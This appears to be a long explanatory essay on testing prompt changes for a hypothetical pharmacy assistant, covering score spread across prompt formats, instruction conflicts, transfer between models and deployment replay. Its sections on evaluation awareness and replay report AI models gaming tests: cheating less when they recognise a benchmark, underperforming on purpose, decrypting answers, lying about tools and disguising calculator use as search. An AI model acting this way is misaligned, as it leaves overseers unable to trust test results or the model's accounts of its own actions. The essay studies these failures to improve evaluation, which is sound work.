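| Model | Average spread over ten tasks, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 |
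| DeepSeek V3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 |

The two larger models' scores varied much less, although the spread still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Taking a majority vote over several formats reduced the average spread to 2.8 points for DeepSeek and 1.8 for GPT-4.1, but requires running the model several times per question. Newer models may well do better, and the figures may not apply to an assistant that writes free text, because the tasks were all classification or multiple choice. Still, a spread of three points is as large as the invented pharmacy's whole gain.

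Part of any such spread is selection bias. If the invented pharmacy tried ten equally good formats on 1,000 questions, and any two formats got different marks on 10% of the questions, the best and worst scores would still typically differ by about 2.2 points. A format that looks bad therefore needs a retest on new questions, just as an unexpectedly bad slice does.

A release report should give the spread and the worst case alongside the mean. The invented pharmacy might report that the new prompt beat the seed by an average of three points over ten formats, with gains of one to five points in individual formats, and that it answered 88% of the safety questions correctly in every format. The last figure matters most for safety, because a customer who needs a warning gets an answer from only one format. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping such measures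 separate and setting minimum results before the runs.

### Long conversations

Optimisers often work with single questions, but a customer may ask about a dose after ten messages about a missing parcel. According to *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a review of research on how models handle many instructions, accuracy fell between the first and last turns of a conversation by more than 11% with a single constraint and by more than 38% with several at once.

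A simple test is to put harmless messages before an existing question and score the last reply with each prompt. The invented pharmacy could use one, five and fifteen earlier messages. In another version, the first message could contain a fact that the last reply depends on, such as a customer's use of warfarin. If the assistant stops following a rule, repeating it at the end of the prompt may help. *Instruction Capacity* reports that this often restored compliance to 90–100% when a prompt contained many requirements.

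Pauses in a conversation can matter as well as its length. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a fault in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released a change meant to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive because it no longer had a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's staff all failed to catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. A test that sends each message immediately after the last would also have missed it.

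### A length limit in Claude Code's system prompt

Another fault that spring came from one line of the system prompt. Anthropic was preparing Claude Code for a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote more than its predecessor. The extra text helped on hard problems but made the model more expensive to run. Among other measures, Anthropic added an instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail.

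Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks and saw no loss on the evaluations it ran, so it released the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. It was already investigating complaints about Claude Code that dated back to early March. The idle-session bug had caused some of them. Others came from a decision on 4 March to lower the default amount of reasoning, which Anthropic reversed on 7 April. The changes affected different users at different times, so at first the complaints were hard to tell from normal variation in feedback.

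During the investigation, Anthropic ran more ablations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, and used a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, the length limit lowered the score by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limit in its 20 April release, four days after introducing it.

Anthropic doesn't say what that evaluation measured or how many others it ran. When a company tests many prompt lines on many evaluations, a few scores will drop by chance, but this drop appeared on two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Removing the line didn't require stronger evidence, because longer replies are a minor drawback if the code is better. The earlier tests either were too small to detect a 3% loss or left out the kind of work that got worse, in which case running them for more weeks would not have helped.

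Anthropic then announced several controls:

- It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.
- It will continue the ablations, to understand what each line does.
- It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
- It has written guidance to ensure that a change meant for one model reaches only that model. The length limit addressed a habit of Opus 4.7 but also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.
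- Any change that could make the model less capable will go through a trial period, a broader set of evaluations and a gradual rollout.
- More of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public, and it will improve its internal code-review tool.

A person probably wrote this line, but an optimiser could easily produce one like it.

### Why lines that are harmless alone can do damage together

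Anthropic says that the length limit hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. If one line changes a score by a and another changes it by b, the two together change it by a + b + i, where i is their interaction. Testing each line alone measures a and b but not i.

Instructions can interact because a reply has limited space. The invented pharmacy's prompt might limit replies to 60 words, require a 35-word warning about painkillers and require a 30-word notice about delivery delays. The model can follow any two of these instructions together, but all three apply when a customer asks for painkillers by Friday, so it has to exceed the limit or shorten the warning or the notice. A reply that met the limit by cutting the warning would pass a test that checks only length.

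Anand and Chattaraj (2026) measured how often instructions clash when combined in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*. They randomly combined 22 instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required heading. Models followed a single instruction about 96% of the time. With 20 at once, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. Random combinations overstate the problem because some are impossible to satisfy, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150.

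The tests of instruction pairs are therefore more informative. Of 231 pairs, 15 were logically impossible to satisfy together. About 12% of the rest failed together significantly more often than their separate success rates predicted. The 95% interval printed beside that estimate, 4.6 to 11.6%, excludes it, so the evidence supports little more precision than "roughly one pair in ten". In one example, GPT-5-mini followed an instruction to reply in JSON, a structured data format, and thereby broke four others, including one that required a heading, without indicating that it had dropped them.

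Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, likewise found that growing conflict between instructions helps explain why models follow fewer of them as a prompt gets longer. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes earlier research in which the strongest models' performance held steady up to a certain number of instructions and then deteriorated faster. A team could therefore add several lines safely and then find that the next one lowers performance, even though nothing is wrong with the line itself.

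Instructions can also interfere with a task without contradicting it. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, took problems that a model had solved, described five features of its correct answer and added them to the problem as requirements. The model could have met them all by giving the same answer again. With the requirements added, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 96.7% of the mathematics problems, 92.6% of the programming problems and 85.0% of the questions that required several facts.

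Some of this loss is unrelated to the requirements, because a model that solved a problem once may fail on a second attempt. Qi and colleagues tested this with six open models on mathematics problems, which they reworded to the same length without adding requirements. The models lost about 5% of their correct answers on average, compared with about 11% when the requirements were present, so the requirements seem to account for roughly half of the loss. In the failed attempts, the models' internal attention was more concentrated on the requirements, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the requirements distracted the models from the problem.

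Ablation can also miss interactions. If two lines both ask for brevity, removing either one leaves the other in force, so each looks harmless. A prompt of 20 lines has 190 pairs, too many to test for every release. Removing single lines first, then whole groups on one subject, such as everything about length, is more practical. Adding lines one at a time can reject a line that helps only alongside others. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) studied prompts with seven components, none relevant to the task, that improved a very small model's reasoning score. Two components lowered accuracy when added, yet the complete prompt did best, and removing any one component made it worse.

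### Moving an optimised prompt to another model

An optimiser that learns from one model's mistakes may write instructions that help only that model. On MATH-500, GEPA's prompt helped DeepSeek largely by stopping it from reaching its output limit before it answered, and a model that already answers within its limit would not benefit from this.

Marchenko and Somov tested whether gains transfer between models. They optimised prompts on Gemma 3 12B, and four of these prompts significantly improved its results on the group that had scored worst under the seed prompt. Two were for toxic comments in Amharic and two for one genre of MultiNLI. They then ran the same four prompts, unchanged, on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, which were about as accurate as Gemma under the seed prompt. None of the gains held on either model. In three of the eight tests, the gain became a significant loss. In four others,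 the change was negative but could have been chance, and in the last the gain disappeared.

Selection bias can't explain those losses, because a lucky gain would shrink towards zero but not become a loss. The eight differences between Gemma and the other models ranged from 3.8 to 9.8 points, and all were significant. The prompts therefore seem to have fitted Gemma's particular pattern of errors. Four prompts on two yes-or-no tasks are too few to show how often this happens.

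The chess experiments gave a more mixed result. Lesort and colleagues tested 49 combinations of an optimised prompt and a model it was not written for. Accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, lowered the scores of five of the seven others. A prompt written for Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models, improved all seven others. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%, higher than any optimiser had achieved with DeepSeek itself. The starting prompt was a single sentence asking for the best move, so almost any sound chess advice might have improved on it. A team that starts with a carefully written prompt has less to gain from general advice.

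Other studies found that transfer is unreliable. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) exchanged optimised prompts among 11 models on a test of logical inference, and accuracy fell by 1.4 points on average. In *APO-DD* (2026), where the task was to separate overlapping conversations, some prompts that had improved Qwen3.5-9B's performance did worse than the seed prompt on Gemma-4-12B. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best prompt templates failed to transfer even between models of the same family.

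A new version of a model can also behave very differently under the same instructions. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had models review about two dozen research papers. When told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended accepting 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 recommended accepting 12%. Rewording the instructions moved any one model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between the two versions was always at least 43 points. These figures don't show which version judged better. But if the invented pharmacy's provider replaced the model used as a judge, every score could shift without any change in the assistant's replies.

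### Retesting when the model changes

A team could reasonably reply that its prompt doesn't need to work everywhere. The invented pharmacy's customers use one model, and a prompt that corrects that model's tendencies helps them even if it would make another model perform worse. This is a good answer as long as the team retests the prompt whenever the model changes. Marchenko and Somov's results would then justify scheduling a test but not rejecting the prompt today.

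The retest should include the seed prompt. Suppose the invented pharmacy's optimised prompt scores 83% on the current model and 86% on its replacement. The seed prompt might score 89% on the replacement, because the new model no longer makes the mistakes that the optimised prompt was written to correct. If the team tested only the optimised prompt, it would see an improvement and miss that the seed prompt now scores higher.

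Optimising again for the new model doesn't guarantee an improvement either. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes moving a system from Claude 3 Haiku to Nova 2 Lite. The old prompt worked surprisingly well on the new model, and neither manual nor automatic rewriting produced a clearly better one. With some automatically rewritten prompts, the model made fewer errors on the basic test set because it said "I don't know" more often, but its accuracy on HotpotQA fell. The old prompt, the seed and any new candidate should therefore all go through the same tests.

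The team also has to know when the model has changed. Marchenko and Somov warn that a provider can alter a hosted model without changing its name. The team should use a fixed version if the provider offers one. It can also run the same few hundred questions every week to detect unexpected shifts. If the assistant switches to a backup model during an outage, the team needs to test the optimised prompt on that model too, or write a separate one for it.

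Running the model again is often cheap. Marchenko and Somov's check on a second model cost less than $2.50 per benchmark, but the answers were very short and a program could mark them. For the invented pharmacy, the main expense would be the pharmacist's time.

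## Why behaviour in use differs from behaviour on test items

Suppose the invented pharmacy's team found a prompt with which the assistant answered all 1,000 of the pharmacist's questions correctly, in every run and format. The assistant could still give thousands of wrong replies a month, because the result applies only to requests like the pharmacist's. Customers ask about other things, and in a different mix. They also have to describe their problem, understand the reply and act on it.

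### When the mix of requests changes

The error rate in use depends on how often each type of request occurs and how often the assistant gets that type wrong:

E = Σ fₜ × eₜ

Here fₜ is the share of requests of type t, and eₜ is the error rate on that type. A test can estimate eₜ, but fₜ depends on the requests customers send.

The invented pharmacy's new prompt made fewer errors overall than the seed on the 1,000 fresh questions, but far more errors on medicine-safety questions. The table splits the other questions into two types and applies the same error rates to three mixes of requests. In the third mix, the pharmacy has opened a parcel-tracking page that takes over 90% of conversations about deliveries and refunds.

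| Invented pharmacy's requests | Seed prompt's errors | New prompt's errors | Share of test | Share of an ordinary month | Share after the tracking page opens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliveries and refunds | 20% | 12.5% | 64% | 67% | 17% |
| Prescriptions | 23% | 25% | 30% | 31% | 78% |
| Medicine safety | 5% | 25% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| **Overall errors, seed prompt** | | | 20.0% | 20.6% | 21.6% |
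| **Overall errors, new prompt** | | | 17.0% | 16.6% | 22.9% |

The new prompt does four points better than the seed in an ordinary month but worse after the tracking page opens, although nobody has changed the prompt or the model. The loss on prescriptions comes from only six of 300 questions and could be due to chance. Without that loss, the two prompts would be almost level after the page opens.

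The overall gain is a weighted average of the gains on each type of request. Here those gains are 7.5, −2 and −20 points, so a change in the mix of requests could move the overall gain anywhere between −20 and 7.5 points. If a prompt is at least as good as the seed on every type, no change in the mix can make it worse than the seed overall. This is another reason to investigate a loss on a rare type of request, since that type could become more common.

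A team that knows its current mix can redo this calculation in minutes, but the result is right only if the error rate within each type stays the same. That rate might change. The tracking page would answer the easy parcel questions and leave the assistant with the lost orders and disputed refunds, so the 12.5% error rate would probably rise.

### Requests and conversations that the test leaves out

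Reweighting can't account for types of request missing from the test, because the team has no error rate for them to put in the formula. Customers might send a photograph of loose tablets, or ask about a medicine that went on sale last week. If such requests made up 5% of the total, a prompt with no errors on everything else could have an overall error rate of 0 to 5%. At the invented pharmacy, that would be up to 25,000 conversations with errors a month.

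A related problem is that a test item usually fixes everything up to the reply, whereas in a real conversation each reply influences what the customer writes next. Suppose a customer asks for a painkiller without mentioning that they take warfarin. With the seed prompt, the assistant asks what other medicines they take, learns about the warfarin and warns them. With the new prompt, it recommends ibuprofen straight away. If the pharmacist's test question already mentions warfarin, both prompts may produce the right warning and get the same mark.

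One way to test this is to have a second model play the customer and respond to whatever the assistant writes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of this kind for conversations about mental health and self-harm, in which OpenAI scores every reply instead of only the last one. The results depend on how realistically the second model plays its part.

### Memory and personalisation

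In most benchmarks, the model receives each question on its own, with no information about who is asking. Many products add the user's earlier conversations, searches or saved preferences to the request. To measure the effect, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users for *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, who pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and copied the replies into a survey. The researchers also sent the same prompts repeatedly to the underlying models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without user history.

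Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations, and the replies to each varied more in real accounts than in models without user history. The models without user history named Tesla 93% of the time when asked to recommend companies, compared with 35% in real accounts. Users may well want that variety in recommendations, but not in answers to factual questions. One prompt was a multiple-choice question about medicine from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, and the replies in real accounts included all four possible answers.

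Wang and colleagues picked benchmark questions on which the models already gave varying answers, so answers to typical questions would probably vary less. They also ran 514 MMLU questions with simulated users, each with either a borrowed chat history or a written profile. Gemini scored lower with every simulated user than in any run without one. Scores varied between simulated users by about as much as the 3.7 points separating first and fifth place on a public leaderboard.

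On 23% of the questions, adding chat histories led GPT-4o mini to give at least one answer that had not appeared in ten ordinary runs. Ten more ordinary runs would also have produced some new answers, so personalisation accounts for only part of that figure. The comparison with real accounts does not isolate the effect of personalisation either, because ChatGPT and Gemini add their own system prompts and tools as well as the user's history.

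If the invented pharmacy's assistant has access to past orders, the team should attach realistic order histories to its test questions. An old order for children's paracetamol might lead the model to answer a new question as if it were about a child.

### A model alone and a person using it

The largest gap between test scores and results in use comes from a randomised trial led by researchers at Oxford. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to list possible causes of the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly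 internet search.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. In every group that used a model, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these groups, and its odds of naming at least one relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

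Information was lost during the conversations. The models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. In 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 participants gave only part of the necessary information in their first message. Seven of them mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

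Even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants had trouble telling which. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so shorter lists may account for some of the omissions. But a correct warning mixed in with wrong suggestions may be of little use to a customer deciding what to do.

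Two tests without human participants failed to predict these results. The first used 236 exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on these questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. In the second, a language model played the patient and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' scores were only weakly related to real participants' choice of action, and unrelated to real participants' ability to name conditions.

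The trial ran from August to October 2024, and newer models may ask better questions and give clearer explanations. The participants were also paid £2.25 to act out a scenario, without the worry or first-hand knowledge of someone who is ill. The gap could therefore be quite different in real use today. But better medical knowledge alone wouldn't close it, since the models tested already named a relevant condition almost every time they were given the full facts.

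The hypothetical pharmacy could run a small version of this trial by asking 100 people per prompt to act as customers, then checking what they would buy or do. That sample would be too small to confirm a three-point gain, but large enough to detect a gap the size of the one in the Oxford trial. A third group using the pharmacy's ordinary help pages would be worth adding, because the new prompt could outperform the seed prompt and still leave customers no better off than with no assistant.

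### Three patterns in a review of deployments

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, by Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), collects 28 cases from education, software, healthcare and law in which good scores did not lead to good results. They group the failures into three patterns:

- **Proxy displacement** means that the score measures a convenient substitute for what matters. A US health programme used predicted costs to decide who needed extra care. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients.
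- **Temporal collapse** means treating a short-term result as a lasting one. Some mental-health chatbots reduced symptoms within two or three weeks, but the evidence of benefit at longer follow-up is weak.
- **Distributional concealment** means that a good average hides poor results for some people or places. Personalised learning systems, for example, can raise average test scores while helping weaker students much less than stronger ones.

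Mondal and Bhardwaj chose these cases to illustrate failure, so their review can't show how often a good score leads to a bad result. They also give the number of cases as 28, 25 and 24 in different places. Many of the systems are not generative AI, including a tenant-screening score and heart-monitor alarms. In at least one case, the harm is an inference from other research, namely that AI summaries probably weaken memory because students no longer have to recall the material themselves.

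The patterns still make a useful checklist. Mondal and Bhardwaj partly agree that they only show the need for better benchmarks, but point out that a harder test of predicting costs would still measure costs and not medical need. The invented pharmacy's slices address the problem of averages, but its tests so far would not show whether customers take their medicines correctly a month later.

### When a model recognises a test

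The model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The invented pharmacist's questions are complete, correctly spelled and limited to one point each, so a model could easily recognise them as a test. It might then add a warning that it would leave out for a customer who typed "ibuprofen ok w warfarin??".

One way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask the model whether a conversation looks like a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that leading models answer with accuracy well above chance. But Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) note in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that the question itself suggests a test. Developers more often use a second model to search the first model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but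 this misses any recognition that the first model doesn't write down.

A probe looks for awareness in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. Researchers run the model on pairs of prompts, such as one stating that it is talking to a real user and one stating that it is talking to an evaluator. The average difference between the activations gives a direction, v. For a new prompt x with activations a(x), the score

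s(x) = a(x) · v

shows which of the two it resembles more. Nguyen and colleagues applied a probe to Llama-3.3-70B on four sets of prompts for testing deception. The probe classified 37% of the prompts in one set as test-like, and between 81% and 100% in the other three.

Probes and written reasoning can give very different results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared them on six open models. In every model, the best probe distinguished test prompts from real conversations better than chance. But at most 6.1% of any model's replies showed even weak signs of awareness, and the probe's score barely predicted which ones. Stated awareness therefore probably underestimates how often models recognise a test. Probes may overestimate it, because they can react to style. Nguyen and colleagues found that their probe also classified some real users'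 maths questions as test-like.

Recent rates of evaluation awareness are high in some safety tests. The OpenAI figures below come from the company's system card and count remarks in the model's reasoning. The Anthropic figures come from that company's system card, as quoted by the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and count transcripts in which internal readings linked awareness to a specific choice the model made. The two companies' rates therefore aren't comparable.

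| Model | Test | Rate of awareness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, at the same reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same, at maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work inside OpenAI | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work inside OpenAI | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's behavioural audit | 32% |
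| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's behavioural audit | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's behavioural audit | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's behavioural audit | 43% |

Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

It is less clear how much awareness changes behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but cut that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick test of one task, and peralice picked the line because it seemed especially revealing. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and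 Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites other studies that link stated awareness to more refusals and inflated safety scores. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites an experiment on open reasoning models in which adding or removing statements of awareness had little effect on the answers.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded when they met a warning or restriction during a long task. All six behaved safely less often in tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured substantially improved its results if the description was correct and substantially worsened them if it was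 wrong. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may push past a warning that it would respect in real work.

Awareness of being tested is a bigger problem for safety tests than for tests of skill because safety tests measure how a model behaves, and a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. It can avoid cheating, for example, but it still can't solve a mathematics problem that is beyond it. Apollo Research concluded that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about its alignment, because the model's awareness was so high and the testing period so short.

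Scores on tests of skill can also mislead, because a model can underperform on purpose or look for the answers. When Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama to hide its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding a note that it was in real use recovered 83% of the loss. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers.

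A model's awareness of being tested distorts a comparison of two prompts only if it affects one more than the other. For example, an optimised prompt could score higher because it makes the model more likely to suspect a test. One check is to repeat the comparison without the cases in which the model mentioned a test under either prompt. OpenAI ran this kind of check when it compared two models on simulated coding work. GPT-6 Astra had 53% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol across all cases, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded cases of stated awareness. Stated awareness therefore probably doesn't explain the improvement, but unstated awareness could have contributed.

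### When offline results do predict use

Some offline tests match real use closely, at least on the feature they measure. OpenAI built its simulated coding work from past conversations, a method similar to replay. It then measured how often models reasoned about how someone would grade, reward or monitor them, and found almost identical rates in the simulation and in production. Stated awareness of being tested did not match as well. It appeared in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's simulated runs and 0.76% of the original conversations, although several other models had produced those conversations.

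In the 2025 personalisation study, simulated users with written profiles came closer to real use than questions without user information. On the recommendation questions, replies in these simulations were at least as varied as those from real accounts. This is a weaker result, because two sets of replies can be equally varied and still recommend different things. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest calibrating simulated users with data from real accounts.

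These tests gave the model a context like the one it has in use, and they measured a narrow feature of the model's own output in the same way in testing and in use. OpenAI also ran its simulation with the same software and system prompt as in production. Simulating the patients in the Oxford trial was harder, because it required predicting what people would report, understand and decide.

At the invented pharmacy, offline scores are therefore more likely to hold in deployment for simple delivery questions than for medicine safety. When a customer asks about a parcel, the assistant only needs the order number to look up the date. When a customer asks about ibuprofen, a safe outcome depends on the customer mentioning that they take warfarin, noticing the warning and deciding not to buy the tablets.

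## Replaying past conversations through a new configuration

The invented pharmacy's assistant holds 500,000 conversations a month, full of misspelled drug names and half-explained symptoms. Replay tests the new configuration on recordings of these conversations. The team takes a conversation up to one of the customer's messages, deletes the reply that followed, and has the new configuration write another. The team can then examine the new reply before any customer sees it.

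The best-documented version of replay is Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI uses to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. **Sample real messages.** OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes the rest.
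2. **Write new replies.** The candidate model answers each message under conditions as close to real use as possible.
3. **Search for new faults.** An automated audit looks through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI isn't yet tracking.
4. **Estimate the rates.** OpenAI fixes the instructions for an automated grader, which labels every reply for each fault on the list. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast for that fault.
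5. **Check the forecasts.** After release, the same grader labels real replies. OpenAI can then see whether the audit missed a fault, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecast was.

Random sampling is what allows the fourth step to produce a rate, which a collection of difficult prompts can't do.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They replayed each model's conversations through its successor to produce forecasts for three releases. They tracked 20 faults, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task.

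Williams and colleagues made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they looked at the results. The table shows some of the best and worst of these, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | Measured rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured rate, GPT-5.4 |
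| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across the three releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

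Assuming that nothing will change works about as well as replay. If we use GPT-5.2's measured rates as the forecasts for GPT-5.4, the median error across the 20 faults is also about 1.5. Williams and colleagues had predicted that replay would beat this method, but it didn't on their registered measure, which scores how probable each forecast makes the observed counts (p = 0.66).

Replay did better on faults whose rates changed substantially. Its forecast was closer than the old rate for eight of the 11 faults whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. This division favours replay, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong about a large change, and nobody knows before release which rates will change. But teams most need to know about large changes, and the old rate cannot predict them.

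In OpenAI's most prominent result, replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%) where a rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for a method based on challenging prompts. The challenging prompts are real ones on which earlier models had misbehaved, and the method predicts a rise if the new model fails more of them than the old one did. Each of the 13 predictions concerns one kind of disallowed content at one release, and only four concern GPT-5.4.

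Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism. Neither the old nor the new model failed any prompt there, and Williams and colleagues counted these ties as misses. Without extremism, replay was right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven. Replay still looks better, but by less than the headline figures suggest. It also works for faults the challenging prompts don't cover, and with those included it was right on 84% of the large changes.

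Calculator hacking shows both the value and the weakness of replay. The fault first appeared in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting the action as a search. Nobody at OpenAI had been looking for it, but Williams and colleagues later found it by running their audit on simulated GPT-5.1 replies, so the audit would have given a warning before release. For GPT-5.4, however, replay predicted that calculator hacking would become much rarer. It instead became three times as common, which was 21 times the predicted rate.

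Replay also can't measure very rare faults. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurred at exactly that rate would be absent from more than a third of samples of 200,000 messages. As with the pharmacist's safety questions, finding no failures only sets an upper bound on the rate.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation is unrealistic or because users' conversations have changed since they were recorded. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Any difference from its real rates came from the simulation, since the model and the conversations were the same. They then compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies to the older conversations to isolate the effect of the change in conversations.

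The simulation caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's, and they have since corrected this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) repeats the same-model check with GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as concealing uncertainty.

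The same document reports that OpenAI had changed its replay software so much since forecasting GPT-5.5's behaviour that it could no longer compare those forecasts fairly with the real rates. To avoid this, a team should keep the old version of its software and grader until it has completed the fifth step.

Models rarely mistook replayed chats for tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of the items in six groups of conventional tests. In its written reasoning, it mentioned being tested less often in replay (0.007%) than in real use (0.018%). A reply to the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes the difference to failing tools and other surprises, which can make a model suspect a test even in real use. The match between simulated and real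 use was much worse in OpenAI's later simulation of coding work, so a team can't assume that replay always keeps models from suspecting a test.

### Simulated tools

Replay is harder when the assistant uses tools. Suppose a customer of the invented pharmacy asked on Monday where a parcel was, and the team replays the message on Friday. The parcel has arrived by then, so a live lookup would return different information from what the old prompt had. The team also doesn't want any refund the assistant issues during the replay to go through.

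OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model play the part of the tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI's staff used a coding agent. They gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that an identical request gets the identical result, including any error
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can safely run commands
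- a database of past tool requests and their results
- access to network services that allows reading but not changing anything

To measure realism, they showed another model the real and the simulated ending of each session and asked it which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds of help, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

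That figure should be treated with some caution because Williams and colleagues had repeatedly revised the simulator's prompt to fool this kind of judge. They also strengthened the judge between revisions, which should have limited the overfitting. In OpenAI's two later system cards, a newer judge chose the simulated ending about 42% of the time, so the simulation was still good, but the judge could now sometimes tell it from the real one.

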